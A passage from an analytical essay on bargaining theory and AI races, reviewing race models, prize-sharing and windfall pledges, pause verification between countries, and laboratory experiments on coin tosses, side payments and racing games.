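The argument depends on what the parties want. Bostrom and colleagues call a value "resource-satiable" if some amount of resources largely fulfils it, as an income guarantee does for poverty. Other aims have no such limit. Someone who wants as many flourishing lives as possible would value the last star as much as the first, and Bostrom and colleagues estimate that humanity could reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars. Almost all of that wealth lies in the distant future, which today's politicians hardly plan for. But if medicine greatly lengthened life, more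 people would expect to be around to enjoy it. *Superintelligence 28* mentions a related possibility, that the benefit of additional wealth will diminish more slowly in future if wealth can buy extra time, and not just more amusements than anyone has time for.

A deal is still possible if only one party has no ceiling. In an even race, that party would want at least half the prize, while a rival with logarithmic values would accept as little as 3 per cent, which leaves 47 per cent to bargain over. If neither party had a ceiling, they would gain nothing from avoiding risk, so, as in the earlier arithmetic, the bargaining range would be only as wide as the damage a race or war would do.

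A party that values dominance itself is harder to satisfy. Suppose each side values being ahead at 1 and being behind at 0. If both value parity at 0.7, they prefer it to an even gamble on supremacy. If both value it at 0.3, they prefer the gamble, and no increase in the world's wealth will change this, because only one side can be ahead. Bostrom and colleagues' remark about controlling one life or ten describes typical individuals, and people who compete to lead a state or an AI company may not be typical.

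Growth from AI may not end scarcity. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, allow that it might largely end scarcity as a cause of conflict, but they cite a forthcoming article by the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal that calls AI abundance a mirage. A country happy with 3 per cent of the wealth would still have to consider what the holder of the other 97 per cent could do to it.

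### Prizes that people refuse to divide

People sometimes refuse to divide a prize that could physically be divided. Political scientists have studied this mostly in disputes over land and holy places. Ron Hassner argues that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and that any disputed territory comes to seem less divisible the longer the dispute lasts. Monica Toft similarly explains some ethnic wars by arguing that a group that sees a homeland as part of its identity will not trade any of it away.

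Stacie Goddard's *Uncommon Ground* (2006) argues that indivisibility arises from the bargaining itself. Leaders choose public justifications for their claims to win supporters. Some justifications let each side recognise that the other also has a legitimate claim, while those that appeal only to a leader's own camp lock both sides into positions where neither can acknowledge the other's demands. Goddard applies this to Ulster during the struggle over Irish self-rule and argues that its indivisibility was not inevitable.

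If she is right, the way governments justify their AI programmes matters long before anyone negotiates. Two governments can each accept the other's need to be able to defend itself, but they can't both accept the other's need to be first.

Toft doubts that it helps much to know that people created the indivisibility, because socially constructed beliefs obstruct a deal as firmly as natural facts do unless they are easy to change. Sosis is more hopeful about land. In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, he says he thinks that sacred objects and buildings are generally indivisible, but that people revere sacred land as an idea whose borders seldom match the actual territory. From 1972 onwards, Israeli governments declared Gaza eternally united with Israel, yet they handed over its governance in 1993 and removed the settlers in 2005. Psychologists have found that sacred values can outweigh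 economic incentives, and that concessions with little material value, such as an apology, can carry great weight. Offering money for something that people hold sacred may therefore achieve less than offering an acknowledgement.

Powell accepts that states may bargain harder over some issues than others, but denies that this explains war, because states that cannot split a prize can still hold a lottery for it. His argument works if the parties care only about who ends up with the prize. But a believer may think it wrong to stake a holy city on a coin toss and right to risk it in battle, and so would not see the lottery and the war as equivalent. Few people hold an AI system sacred, but many would probably feel something similar about tossing a coin for their country's independence.

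### Could a lead become decisive?

Military power would be the whole prize if a lead in AI gave one side a decisive strategic advantage. According to Patell and Guest, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors are among those who think it might, and they propose deliberately preserving a balance of AI capabilities between states. This would mean sharing the ability to build powerful systems, since a share of the proceeds would not protect the other states. MacAskill and Hadshar also take the possibility seriously, and imagine a project that automates nearly the whole economy, quickly builds its own army and disarms every other power without bloodshed. They think the likelihood of this depends on how fast AI improves once it can improve itself, how long that improvement continues, and whether the project can manage without outside suppliers.

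Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle. To be safe from retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy or block almost all of a rival's weapons. Pimpale (2026) warns in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could make this possible. Rendall and colleagues describe the routes that worry analysts: finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or building an impenetrable missile defence. The bargaining theorist James Fearon argues in a 2025 RAND Corporation volume that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect espionage to erode any lead in AI.

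In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that an attacker would need to be nearly certain of success, which is extremely hard to achieve because nobody can rehearse a first strike against the real target. They think a cyberattack on the networks that link leaders to their weapons is the most plausible route, since AI-guided strikes cannot reach command bunkers 700 metres underground. Even a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of 400 warheads would leave 20, and the stakes would be unchanged. Patell and Guest cite Winter-Levy and Lalwani, Jim Mitre and colleagues at RAND, and Coates for the view that many demanding technical conditions would all have to hold. Coates concludes that sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to bring a decisive advantage. The sceptics' case seems stronger as long as retaliation depends on hidden weapons and independent networks,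 but it concerns technology that nobody has yet seen.

What rivals can agree on depends heavily on whether nuclear deterrence survives. Suppose a war today would destroy nine tenths of the prize and each side would have an even chance of winning, so that fighting is worth 0.05 of the prize to B. If deterrence survives, a later war would be just as destructive, and even a much stronger A could gain no more than 0.1 by fighting. A could therefore credibly leave B most of the prize. If A will instead be able to win for certain while destroying only 1 per cent of the prize, B can count on no more than 0.01 later and does better to fight now. Sabotage makes agreement harder because it destroys less than war does. If B had an even chance of stopping A's project while destroying only a fifth of the prize, fighting now would be worth 0.4 to B, and it would attack unless it could rely on a share at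 least that large.

If the sceptics are right, rivals can bargain over income and access much as they do over trade, and a rival hurt by a broken promise loses money but not its independence. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, the parties have to settle who controls the systems before one side pulls ahead. A joint project would not solve this problem for countries outside it. MacAskill and Hadshar think that outsiders would find a consortium of governments harder to restrain than a single state, because it would command more force and perhaps the whole chip supply chain. They would therefore give outsiders major benefits and credible assurances that their sovereignty is safe.

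Governments will probably have to bargain without knowing who is right. Patell and Guest think this uncertainty makes reassurance easier. A rival may be unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would abuse one, so modest reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack. If the rival expects to catch up, the reassurance only has to last until then. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis. The most dangerous case may be one where the leader doubts a decisive advantage is possible, and so sees no need to reassure anyone, while the follower is convinced the leader is about to have one.

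## Models of AI races in which the prize is shared

Bargaining theory takes the damage done by a fight as given, but competitors in an AI race cause the damage themselves by choosing how fast to go and how much safety work to skip. Economists and AI researchers have modeled this choice, and some of their models can show whether competitors would take more care if they had agreed to share the prize.

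### Why competitors cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster, which would destroy the prize for everyone.

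Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. Losing to a rival that avoids disaster is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity" towards its rivals. If *e* is 0.8, the team considers a rival's safe win 80 per cent as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to accept a safety level lower than the leader's by Δ. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking when

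*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. The runner-up could win only by cutting its own safety to 0.05, which would make its expected payoff 0.05. Its expected payoff from losing is the same, because the chance of avoiding disaster is then 0.25 and losing without a disaster is worth 20 per cent of winning. A leader chooses full safety only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

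Adding teams makes the race more dangerous, because the two most capable teams are then likely to be more closely matched. If enmity is 0.5 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the average risk of disaster is 23 per cent with two teams and 45 per cent with five. *Racing to the Precipice* reports that teams may also run greater risks when they know more about each other's capabilities.

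### Pledging the winnings to good causes

A smaller gap between winning and losing should make teams more careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) tests this by adding a pledge to the race model. Every firm promises to give a fraction *τ* of the prize to good causes if it wins. The firms' dislike of those causes, *k*, uses the same scale as enmity, so a *k* of 0.2 means they value a donated dollar at 80 per cent of a dollar they keep.

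The winner's prize is then worth 1 − *τk* to it. The loser gets (1 − *τ*)(1 − *e*) from what the winner keeps and *τ*(1 − *k*) from what the winner gives away. The difference between the two is *e*(1 − *τ*). Dividing this by the value of winning gives the effective enmity, which replaces *e* in the formula for safety:

*e*′ = *e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τk*)

The following table shows this calculation when the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.8 and dislike of the causes is 0.2. The last two columns allow for the chance of disaster.

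| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Winner's safety | Value to the leader | Value to the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Half | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Four fifths | 0.19 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

The leader gives away four fifths of its winnings and still does more than three times as well, because without the pledge there would probably have been a disaster.

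Bova and colleagues assume that the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm can benefit from a safer race while keeping its own winnings. If no firm yet knows how capable it is, pledging the whole prize removes any reason to race, and firms gain from the pledge as long as they don't dislike the causes it funds too much. With two firms and enmity of 0.5, the limit on this dislike, *k*, is about 0.4. With five firms, their formula gives a limit of about 0.67, so firms would sign even if they would rather a rival won than the causes got the money. Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous.

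Firms that already know their capabilities may find it easier still to agree. A leader whose safety would be *s* without a pledge gains from some pledge whenever *k* is below 1/(1 + *s*), which is 0.8 in the worked example and never less than 0.5. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms that signed early would rarely want to withdraw after learning how their capabilities compared, although the leader would often want to reduce its pledge.

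But this conclusion leaves out a leader that is far enough ahead to be fully safe without a pledge. Such a leader gains nothing from its donation and would rather drop the pledge. With two firms, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the case Bova and colleagues treat as typical, the leader is in this position 56 per cent of the time. Its withdrawal would not make the AI less safe, but the good causes would lose the whole donation.

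Bova and colleagues also test only how firms react to new information. They do not model a winner strong enough to ignore the contract, though they acknowledge that a winner might be able to disrupt legal proceedings. In the worked example, the winner's prize is worth 0.84 to it if it pays and 1 if it doesn't, so it will keep its promise only if it would otherwise lose at least 0.16. The pledge works by changing what firms do before anyone wins, so they have to believe in it beforehand. If both firms think there is an even chance that the winner will pay, a pledge of four fifths has the same effect as a certain pledge of two fifths, and the winner's safety is 0.38 instead of 1.

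### Paying the runner-up

The same method applies if the winner pays its rival instead. With two firms, if the winner gives the runner-up a fraction *τ* of the prize, winning is worth 1 − *τe* and losing is worth 1 − (1 − *τ*)*e*. The transfer lowers the value of winning and raises the value of losing, so the effective enmity becomes *e*(1 − 2*τ*)/(1 − *τe*).

With the same lead and enmity as before, the winner can reach full safety by paying the runner-up 42 per cent of the prize or by giving 79 per cent to good causes. The leader would rather give to the causes, which leaves it with a value of 0.84, than pay the rival, which leaves it with 0.67, because it dislikes the rival's gain four times as much as the causes' gain. If it disliked both equally, it would prefer to pay the rival, which would still leave it with 0.67. It would then have to pledge 94 per cent to the causes to reach full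 safety, and would end up no better off than without a pledge.

Consolation prizes get less attention in other race models. Naudé and Dimitri (2020) treated the AI race as a bidding contest but, as Bova and colleagues note, left out safety. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses an evolutionary model, in which developers tend to copy successful strategies and teams that finish together split the prize. Splitting the prize does not always protect safety, because a team that skips precautions finishes first and takes all of it. When the finish is near and skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, careless development tends to spread if its disaster risk is between 33 and 78 per cent, even though the teams would do better collectively if all were careful.

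### Racing for only part of the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies how fast laboratories develop AI instead of how much they spend on safety. Three laboratories start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, a period Gan calls the takeoff. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable, while safety research gets a constant 5 per cent. A slower takeoff leaves more time for safety research. A catastrophe caused by any laboratory ruins all three.

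If there is no catastrophe, every laboratory keeps a basic value, and one also wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Finishing early improves a laboratory's odds of winning but does not guarantee it. A laboratory a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning.

Gan adds up the monthly risk of catastrophe into a total hazard, and calculates how much of that total one more month of delay must remove before a laboratory will accept the delay. Under a common rule that sets one pace for everybody, the threshold is 0.25 per cent, just enough to offset the loss from waiting. A racing laboratory requires 8.3 per cent. Because it bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, it needs three times the reduction, 0.75 per cent, to offset the loss from waiting. The remaining 7.5 per cent comes from the chance of taking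 the prize from the others.

Gan also calculates the outcome if a lottery awards the prize regardless of speed, and if the prize is given half as much weight. The laboratories in the model care only about average payoffs, so splitting the prize equally has the same effect as a fair lottery, and splitting half of it equally while racing for the rest has the same effect as halving its weight.

| Arrangement among the three laboratories | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
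|---|---|---|---|
| They race for the whole prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They share half equally and race for the rest | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| They share all of it equally, or draw lots | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one pace for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. If each laboratory already had to account for all the danger that its own research adds, removing the contest would close only 39 per cent. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent.

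Sharing knowledge would go further than sharing money. If every laboratory published its findings on capabilities immediately, each one's research would move all of them forward and none could get ahead. Gan shows that the laboratories would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, firms publish late and keep some research private, and their findings also reach foreign rivals.

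If a single laboratory slowed to the common-rule pace, its rivals would cut the share of their computing power devoted to capability only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as under the common rule.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by an independent board committee. The Accord sets no speed limit or penalties, so in the model each laboratory gains as much from hurrying as before. Even if the audits led every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the laboratories would put all the rest into capability, and the probability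 of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same share used for safety under a common rule, the probability would be 4 per cent.

These results depend on numbers that Gan assumed. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability, and chose the strength of the contest to produce that figure. The model takes the length of the race as an input and calculates the 69 months.

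If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 4 per cent, and removing the contest closes 44 per cent of the gap on average. If the probability at full speed is below about 12 per cent, impatience and the shared danger are enough to explain the assumed speed without any contest, so sharing the prize might hardly slow the laboratories. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan argues that the model's figure should be higher than general estimates because the model assumes a full-speed takeoff is already happening.

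### Restraint without a contract

Rivals might also hold back without signing an agreement, if each expects the other to respond to what it does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. The firms risk disaster only while the more advanced of them is ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* as it advances and shrink at rate *β* as its rival does.

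The outcome depends on how high the risk is:

- **Low risk:** if the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is the growth both firms give up by keeping pace with safety together, they cannot sustain joint restraint.
- **High risk:** if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, the growth that one firm gives up by slowing down alone, constant racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.
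- **In between:** both racing and restraint are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. The hazard, 0.9, lies between them.

Sharing profits would not help in the low-risk case. It would give two firms a common interest, but even if they pooled everything, they would still prefer to race, because they count only their own losses from a disaster and not the public's.

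In the intermediate case, a leader may have to give up its lead. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and has just reached the safety line. It can slow down and let the other catch up. If both then keep to the safe pace, the leader does better by waiting than by racing. If the rival keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.340 from waiting and 0.345 from racing at once, so it should not wait. A leader that is far ahead of safety keeps racing in any case, because it would lose too much growth by waiting and be exposed to the risk for too long.

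Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh let a firm hide its new systems for a fixed time before releasing them. In the intermediate case, if the risk has a low enough ceiling, restraint lasts only when this delay is short. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival can respond.

Other recent models differ on whether danger deters competitors. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of a possible catastrophe does not affect the race. A catastrophe would hurt a competitor whether it moved first or second, so the risk cancels out when the two options are compared. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different result because a firm in their model can reduce the danger by slowing down.

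Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when more firms divide the same pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. If a firm could credibly commit to a slower pace, its competitors would slow down too.

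Polborn (2025), an earlier model, gives the opposite result on the number of competitors. In that model, the most reckless competitor determines which levels of danger are possible, and additional competitors reduce recklessness. Whether merging several laboratories into a jointly owned project would make the race safer therefore depends on the assumptions. In Gan's model, a race between two laboratories instead of three lasts 28 months and has a 53 per cent probability of catastrophe.

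### How long two countries could keep a pause

Countries have no court to enforce a division of the gains, so each has to watch the other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other, that agree to pause development of more capable AI while safety research continues. Each can cheat by secretly continuing development.

In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 and sole strategic control is worth 4, which the two countries would divide equally in an open race. After allowing for costs and catastrophe risks, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one country cheats and the other does not respond, the cheat gets 3.2 and its rival gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts its programme and both get 1. A 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, because it lowers the average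 payoff from cheating to 2.5, the same as from pausing.

The later in the pause a secret programme begins, the less time inspectors have to discover it. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that begins at month 18 can use eight times as much computing power as one that begins on the first day, so it catches up with the frozen leader sooner. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it began on the first day, 8.6 months if it began after one year and 5.7 months if it began after two.

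Faster discovery requires more monitoring, and neither country will pay more for it than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. In the example, they reach that limit at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. Powell's condition for a failed bargain involves a change in what each side could win by fighting. Here the visible gap between the countries stays the same while the ability to break out grows unseen.

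Several changes would move the date:

| Change to the example | Last month at which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause never holds |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in an open race | 10.8 |
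| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | The pause never holds |

In the last row, the follower is still six months behind but could catch up in 4.4 months. Bargaining theory suggests that rivals should settle while they are nearly equal, but near-equals also have the least time to respond to cheating, so they would need cheaper monitoring from the beginning. If monitoring cost half as much, these two countries could at least start a pause.

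Gan says no evidence guides the values given to survival and control, so 18.9 months is an illustration, not a forecast. The example also assumes much smaller risks than the takeoff scenario, in which an open race leads to catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. With the scenario's own risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to respond would not be believable, and the pause could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The finding that the catch-up time shortens holds more generally, whenever the follower does some research of its own and its computing power keeps growing.

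A guaranteed share would reduce the need for monitoring. With the payoffs in Gan's example, if each country were guaranteed 22 per cent of the value of strategic control whatever happened, successful cheating would be worth no more than the 2.5 that a country gets from the pause. Neither country would then gain by cheating, even without monitoring. But the guarantee would have to bind a country that had just broken one agreement and taken the lead, so it could not depend on that country's promise.

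## Laboratory experiments on side payments, coin flips and AI races

In the models above, a party keeps a deal only while it benefits from doing so. People in laboratory experiments often behave better than that, and sometimes worse. Economists and political scientists have had volunteers compete for small sums of money, offered them ways to avoid the contest, and counted how many accepted and kept to the deal.

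Several of these experiments use a kind of fight that economists call a Tullock contest. Two players compete for a prize of 100 points. Each spends some points, which they don't get back, and a player's chance of winning equals that player's share of the total spending. In theory, if the players are equally strong and care only about their own earnings, each spends 25 points. Each then has an even chance of winning and expects to come out 25 points ahead. Together they spend 50 points, so the fight wastes half of the prize. Real players usually spend more than the theory predicts. They spent significantly more in 28 of the 30 conflict experiments that the economist Roman Sheremeta reviewed.

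### Tosses that the computer enforces

Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014), in *Parity Promotes Peace*, had 180 students at a private American university play 30 rounds for a prize worth $4, and paid them for four rounds picked at random. One player in each pair was stronger. If both spent the same amount on fighting, the stronger player had a 60 per cent chance of winning in some sessions and 80 per cent in others. In half the sessions, the players could first agree to award the prize by a fair coin toss. If either refused, they fought.

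| | Nearly equal players (60:40) | Unequal players (80:20) |
|---|---|---|
| What the stronger player should expect from a fight | 36 | 64 |
| What either player expects from the toss | 50 | 50 |
| Rounds that should end in a fight, in theory | None | All |
| Rounds that ended in a fight | 40% | 63% |
| Stronger players who chose to fight | 33% | 60% |
| Weaker players who chose to fight | 13% | 6% |
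| Prize left after both sides' spending, without a toss | 45 | 55 |
| Prize left after both sides' spending, with a toss on offer | 76 | 76 |

Unequal players fought more often than equal ones, as the theory predicts, but much less often than it predicts. The much stronger players accepted the coin toss 40 per cent of the time, though the theory says they should always have refused. Accepting a toss worth 50 cost them only about 20 cents, because overspending by both sides left them with an average of just 55 in sessions without a toss. They also knew that everyone would change roles after 15 rounds, which may have made an even chance seem fair. A country that expects to lead in AI permanently has no such reason to be generous. Even with the change of roles ahead, the much stronger players chose to fight more often as the rounds went by.

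A fair coin toss was worth only 50 to the stronger player, who could expect 64 from fighting. A toss weighted 80 to 20 in that player's favour would have been worth 80 to the stronger player and 20 to the weaker one, who could expect only 4 from fighting. Any weighting that gave the stronger player between a 64 and a 96 per cent chance of winning would have suited both. Kimbrough and colleagues point out that some weighting would suit both sides in every costly conflict, but they tested only the fair coin, so it remains unknown whether students would accept a toss that openly favoured the stronger side.

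### Tosses that the loser can ignore

The computer's enforcement removed the problem Powell saw in lotteries, that the loser can still fight. *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) tested coin tosses without that enforcement. In the experiment, 198 students played 30 rounds for a $1 prize, each against the same equally strong opponent throughout. After seeing the result of a toss, each player could accept it or start a fight. A loser who accepted got nothing, while a loser who fought could expect to gain 25 cents, so in theory no loser should ever accept.

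In one version, every pair saw the toss automatically. In a second, both players had to ask for the toss. In a third, both had to ask and each paid 5 cents if the toss went ahead. The figures below cover rounds 5 to 29, because behaviour was erratic in the first few rounds and changed again at the end.

| | Automatic toss | Toss on request, free | Toss on request, 5 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
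| Students | 44 | 62 | 92 |
| Rounds in which the pair saw a toss | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Losers who accepted the result | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| Rounds without a fight | 54% | 41% | 20% |

Well over half of the losers accepted the result, although nothing obliged them to. Repetition probably explains much of this. Two players who always respected the toss would average 50 cents a round each, twice what they could expect from fighting, and cheating would put that at risk. Strictly self-interested players would still cheat in round 30, the last round, because they would have nothing left to protect. Expecting this, they would also cheat in round 29, and so on back to the first round. The students did not behave that way. But the last round is the one most like a single draw for control of AI, and the published rates leave it out.

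Players who had paid the fee for a coin toss were more likely to respect the result, and Kimbrough and colleagues think that paying showed each player that the other meant to cooperate. But the fee put off most pairs, fights became more frequent, and average earnings did not improve. Five of the pairs who never bought a toss did better than any pair could have done by buying one every time. They fought in every round but spent almost nothing, so each fight was in effect a nearly free lottery. This limited the fighting without an agreed procedure, but it worked only because neither player took advantage of the other's low spending.

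### Paying a rival not to fight

Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, tested side payments on 104 undergraduates. Pairs of equally strong players competed for a prize of 60 points, worth $2. Players met a new opponent in each of the 30 rounds, so nobody could build a reputation with a particular partner. In two of the three versions, one player could offer the other money to stay out of the fight. A player who accepted the money gave up any claim to the prize in the binding version, but could keep the money and fight anyway in the non-binding version.

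Each side could in theory expect 15 from a fight. A binding offer of 15 should therefore always succeed, and no one should make a non-binding offer, because they would gain nothing from it.

| | No payments | Binding payments | Non-binding payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | – | 26.2 | 11.0 |
| Rounds without a fight | None | 67.5% | 14.4% |
| Average spending per player in a fight | 29.3 | 26.5 | 24.0 |
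| Prize left for the pair, out of 60 | 1.4 | 42.8 | 18.7 |

Players refused about a third of the binding offers they received. The refused offers averaged 23.3, far more than the roughly 3.5 that players earned when they went on to fight. Players accepted 17 per cent of offers below 20, 69 per cent of those between 20 and 40, and all of those above 40. The average accepted offer was 27.7, close to half of the prize. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some players enjoy winning for its own sake and that others resent an unequal split, particularly when chance has decided who makes the offer.

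The argument that a rival might settle for about 3 per cent of an enormous prize assumes the rival would compare its share only with what it could get by racing. The students seem to have compared their share with the other player's as well. A government that did the same might turn down an offer that would make its country many times richer.

Non-binding payments usually failed to prevent a fight. Recipients accepted 327 payments above zero, but only 78 rounds passed without a fight, so in at least three quarters of cases the recipient took the money and then fought the person who had paid. Larger offers worked better. Players stayed out of the fight in 9 per cent of cases when the offer was below 20 and in 46 per cent when it was above 40. Even so, players earned more when payments were possible. Those who could make offers earned an average of 4.7 a round and recipients earned 14, compared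 with 0.7 when nobody could pay. Lower spending by players who fought accounted for 61 per cent of the gain.

Kimbrough and Sheremeta compare such payments to the foreign aid that countries give to possible aggressors. Their result looks much worse than that of the coin-toss experiment, where 58 per cent of losers accepted an unenforced toss, but the two experiments differ in several ways. The students who tossed coins kept the same opponent for 30 rounds, while those who took payments were not deliberately matched with the same victim again. Nobody varied only this feature, so the difference in results may also be partly due to the coin, which treats both players alike.

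### Fights when power is about to shift

In the experiments described so far, a student's chances in each round were the same whether they had won or lost the one before. A few other experiments have built a power shift into the game.

*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) used laboratory games to separate two common explanations of war, private information and the commitment problem. The commitment problem sharply increased the number of conflicts. Private information made no significant difference when power was about to shift. For AI, this suggests that inspections that only reveal each side's strength would not remove the main cause of conflict, although inspections may still be needed to make promises enforceable.

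Repetition seems to have helped the students with their coins, but it can do harm when the players' bargaining strength changes. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) reports an experiment based on a model of this situation, in which players repeatedly divide a resource. The model predicts more waste when the players are more likely to meet again, just as greater patience made the deal fail in the worked example from Powell's model.

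Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high costs of fighting almost eliminated wars caused by shifts in power when the rising side's first offer was large enough. Both conditions appear in the theory, and the experiment adds evidence that people respond to the two together. An AI leader would come closest to this case if its rivals could still hurt it badly and it offered them a generous share without delay.

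### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran an online AI race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Participants played in pairs as rival AI developers, and the analysis covers 338 people. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. Each race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a one in five chance of ending after each round, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

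Each unsafe choice raised the risk of a setback. A player who had made only unsafe choices faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group, and a player who had made half as many faced half that risk. The risk applied only to the winner, or to both players after a tie, and they lost everything they had earned if a setback occurred.

The average payoffs for a nine-round race show how strong the temptation was:

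| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe round against a rival who is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

Two careless players do very badly at the higher levels of risk. But a player can beat a careful rival with a single unsafe round, which adds little risk, so the last column hardly changes. The careful rival ends with about 9 points.

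Participants often chose unsafe development, even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. In a comparison planned in advance, Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. A separate test of participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The following results are more tentative because they come from patterns the researchers looked for afterwards.

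The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen the safe option, an unsafe choice by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80 per cent. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been careful, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This effect was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's opening choice. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

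To interpret these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players in which successful strategies spread. When the pressure to copy success was strong, the strategy that spread most was to always be unsafe at 10 per cent risk, to begin unsafe and then copy the rival at 60 per cent, and to begin safe and then copy the rival at 90 per cent. The simulation matched the participants best when that pressure was weak and much of the behaviour was random, which suggests that people followed these strategies only loosely.

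If imitation is as important as it seems, an early promise to be careful could be more effective than a stiff penalty, since players tend to answer one reckless move with another. But the player who finished behind always got none of the 100 points, so the experiment did not test the effect of dividing the prize. The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman predicts that giving the loser a share would make both sides more careful, and this game could easily be adapted to test that. The game also differed from the race models in that a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a catastrophe in the models hurts everyone.

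### Language models as players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They tested races between two players and added races with three, four and five. They kept the progress rules, the prize and the risk formula, and used a program to calculate the results so that a model's arithmetic mistakes could not change the score.

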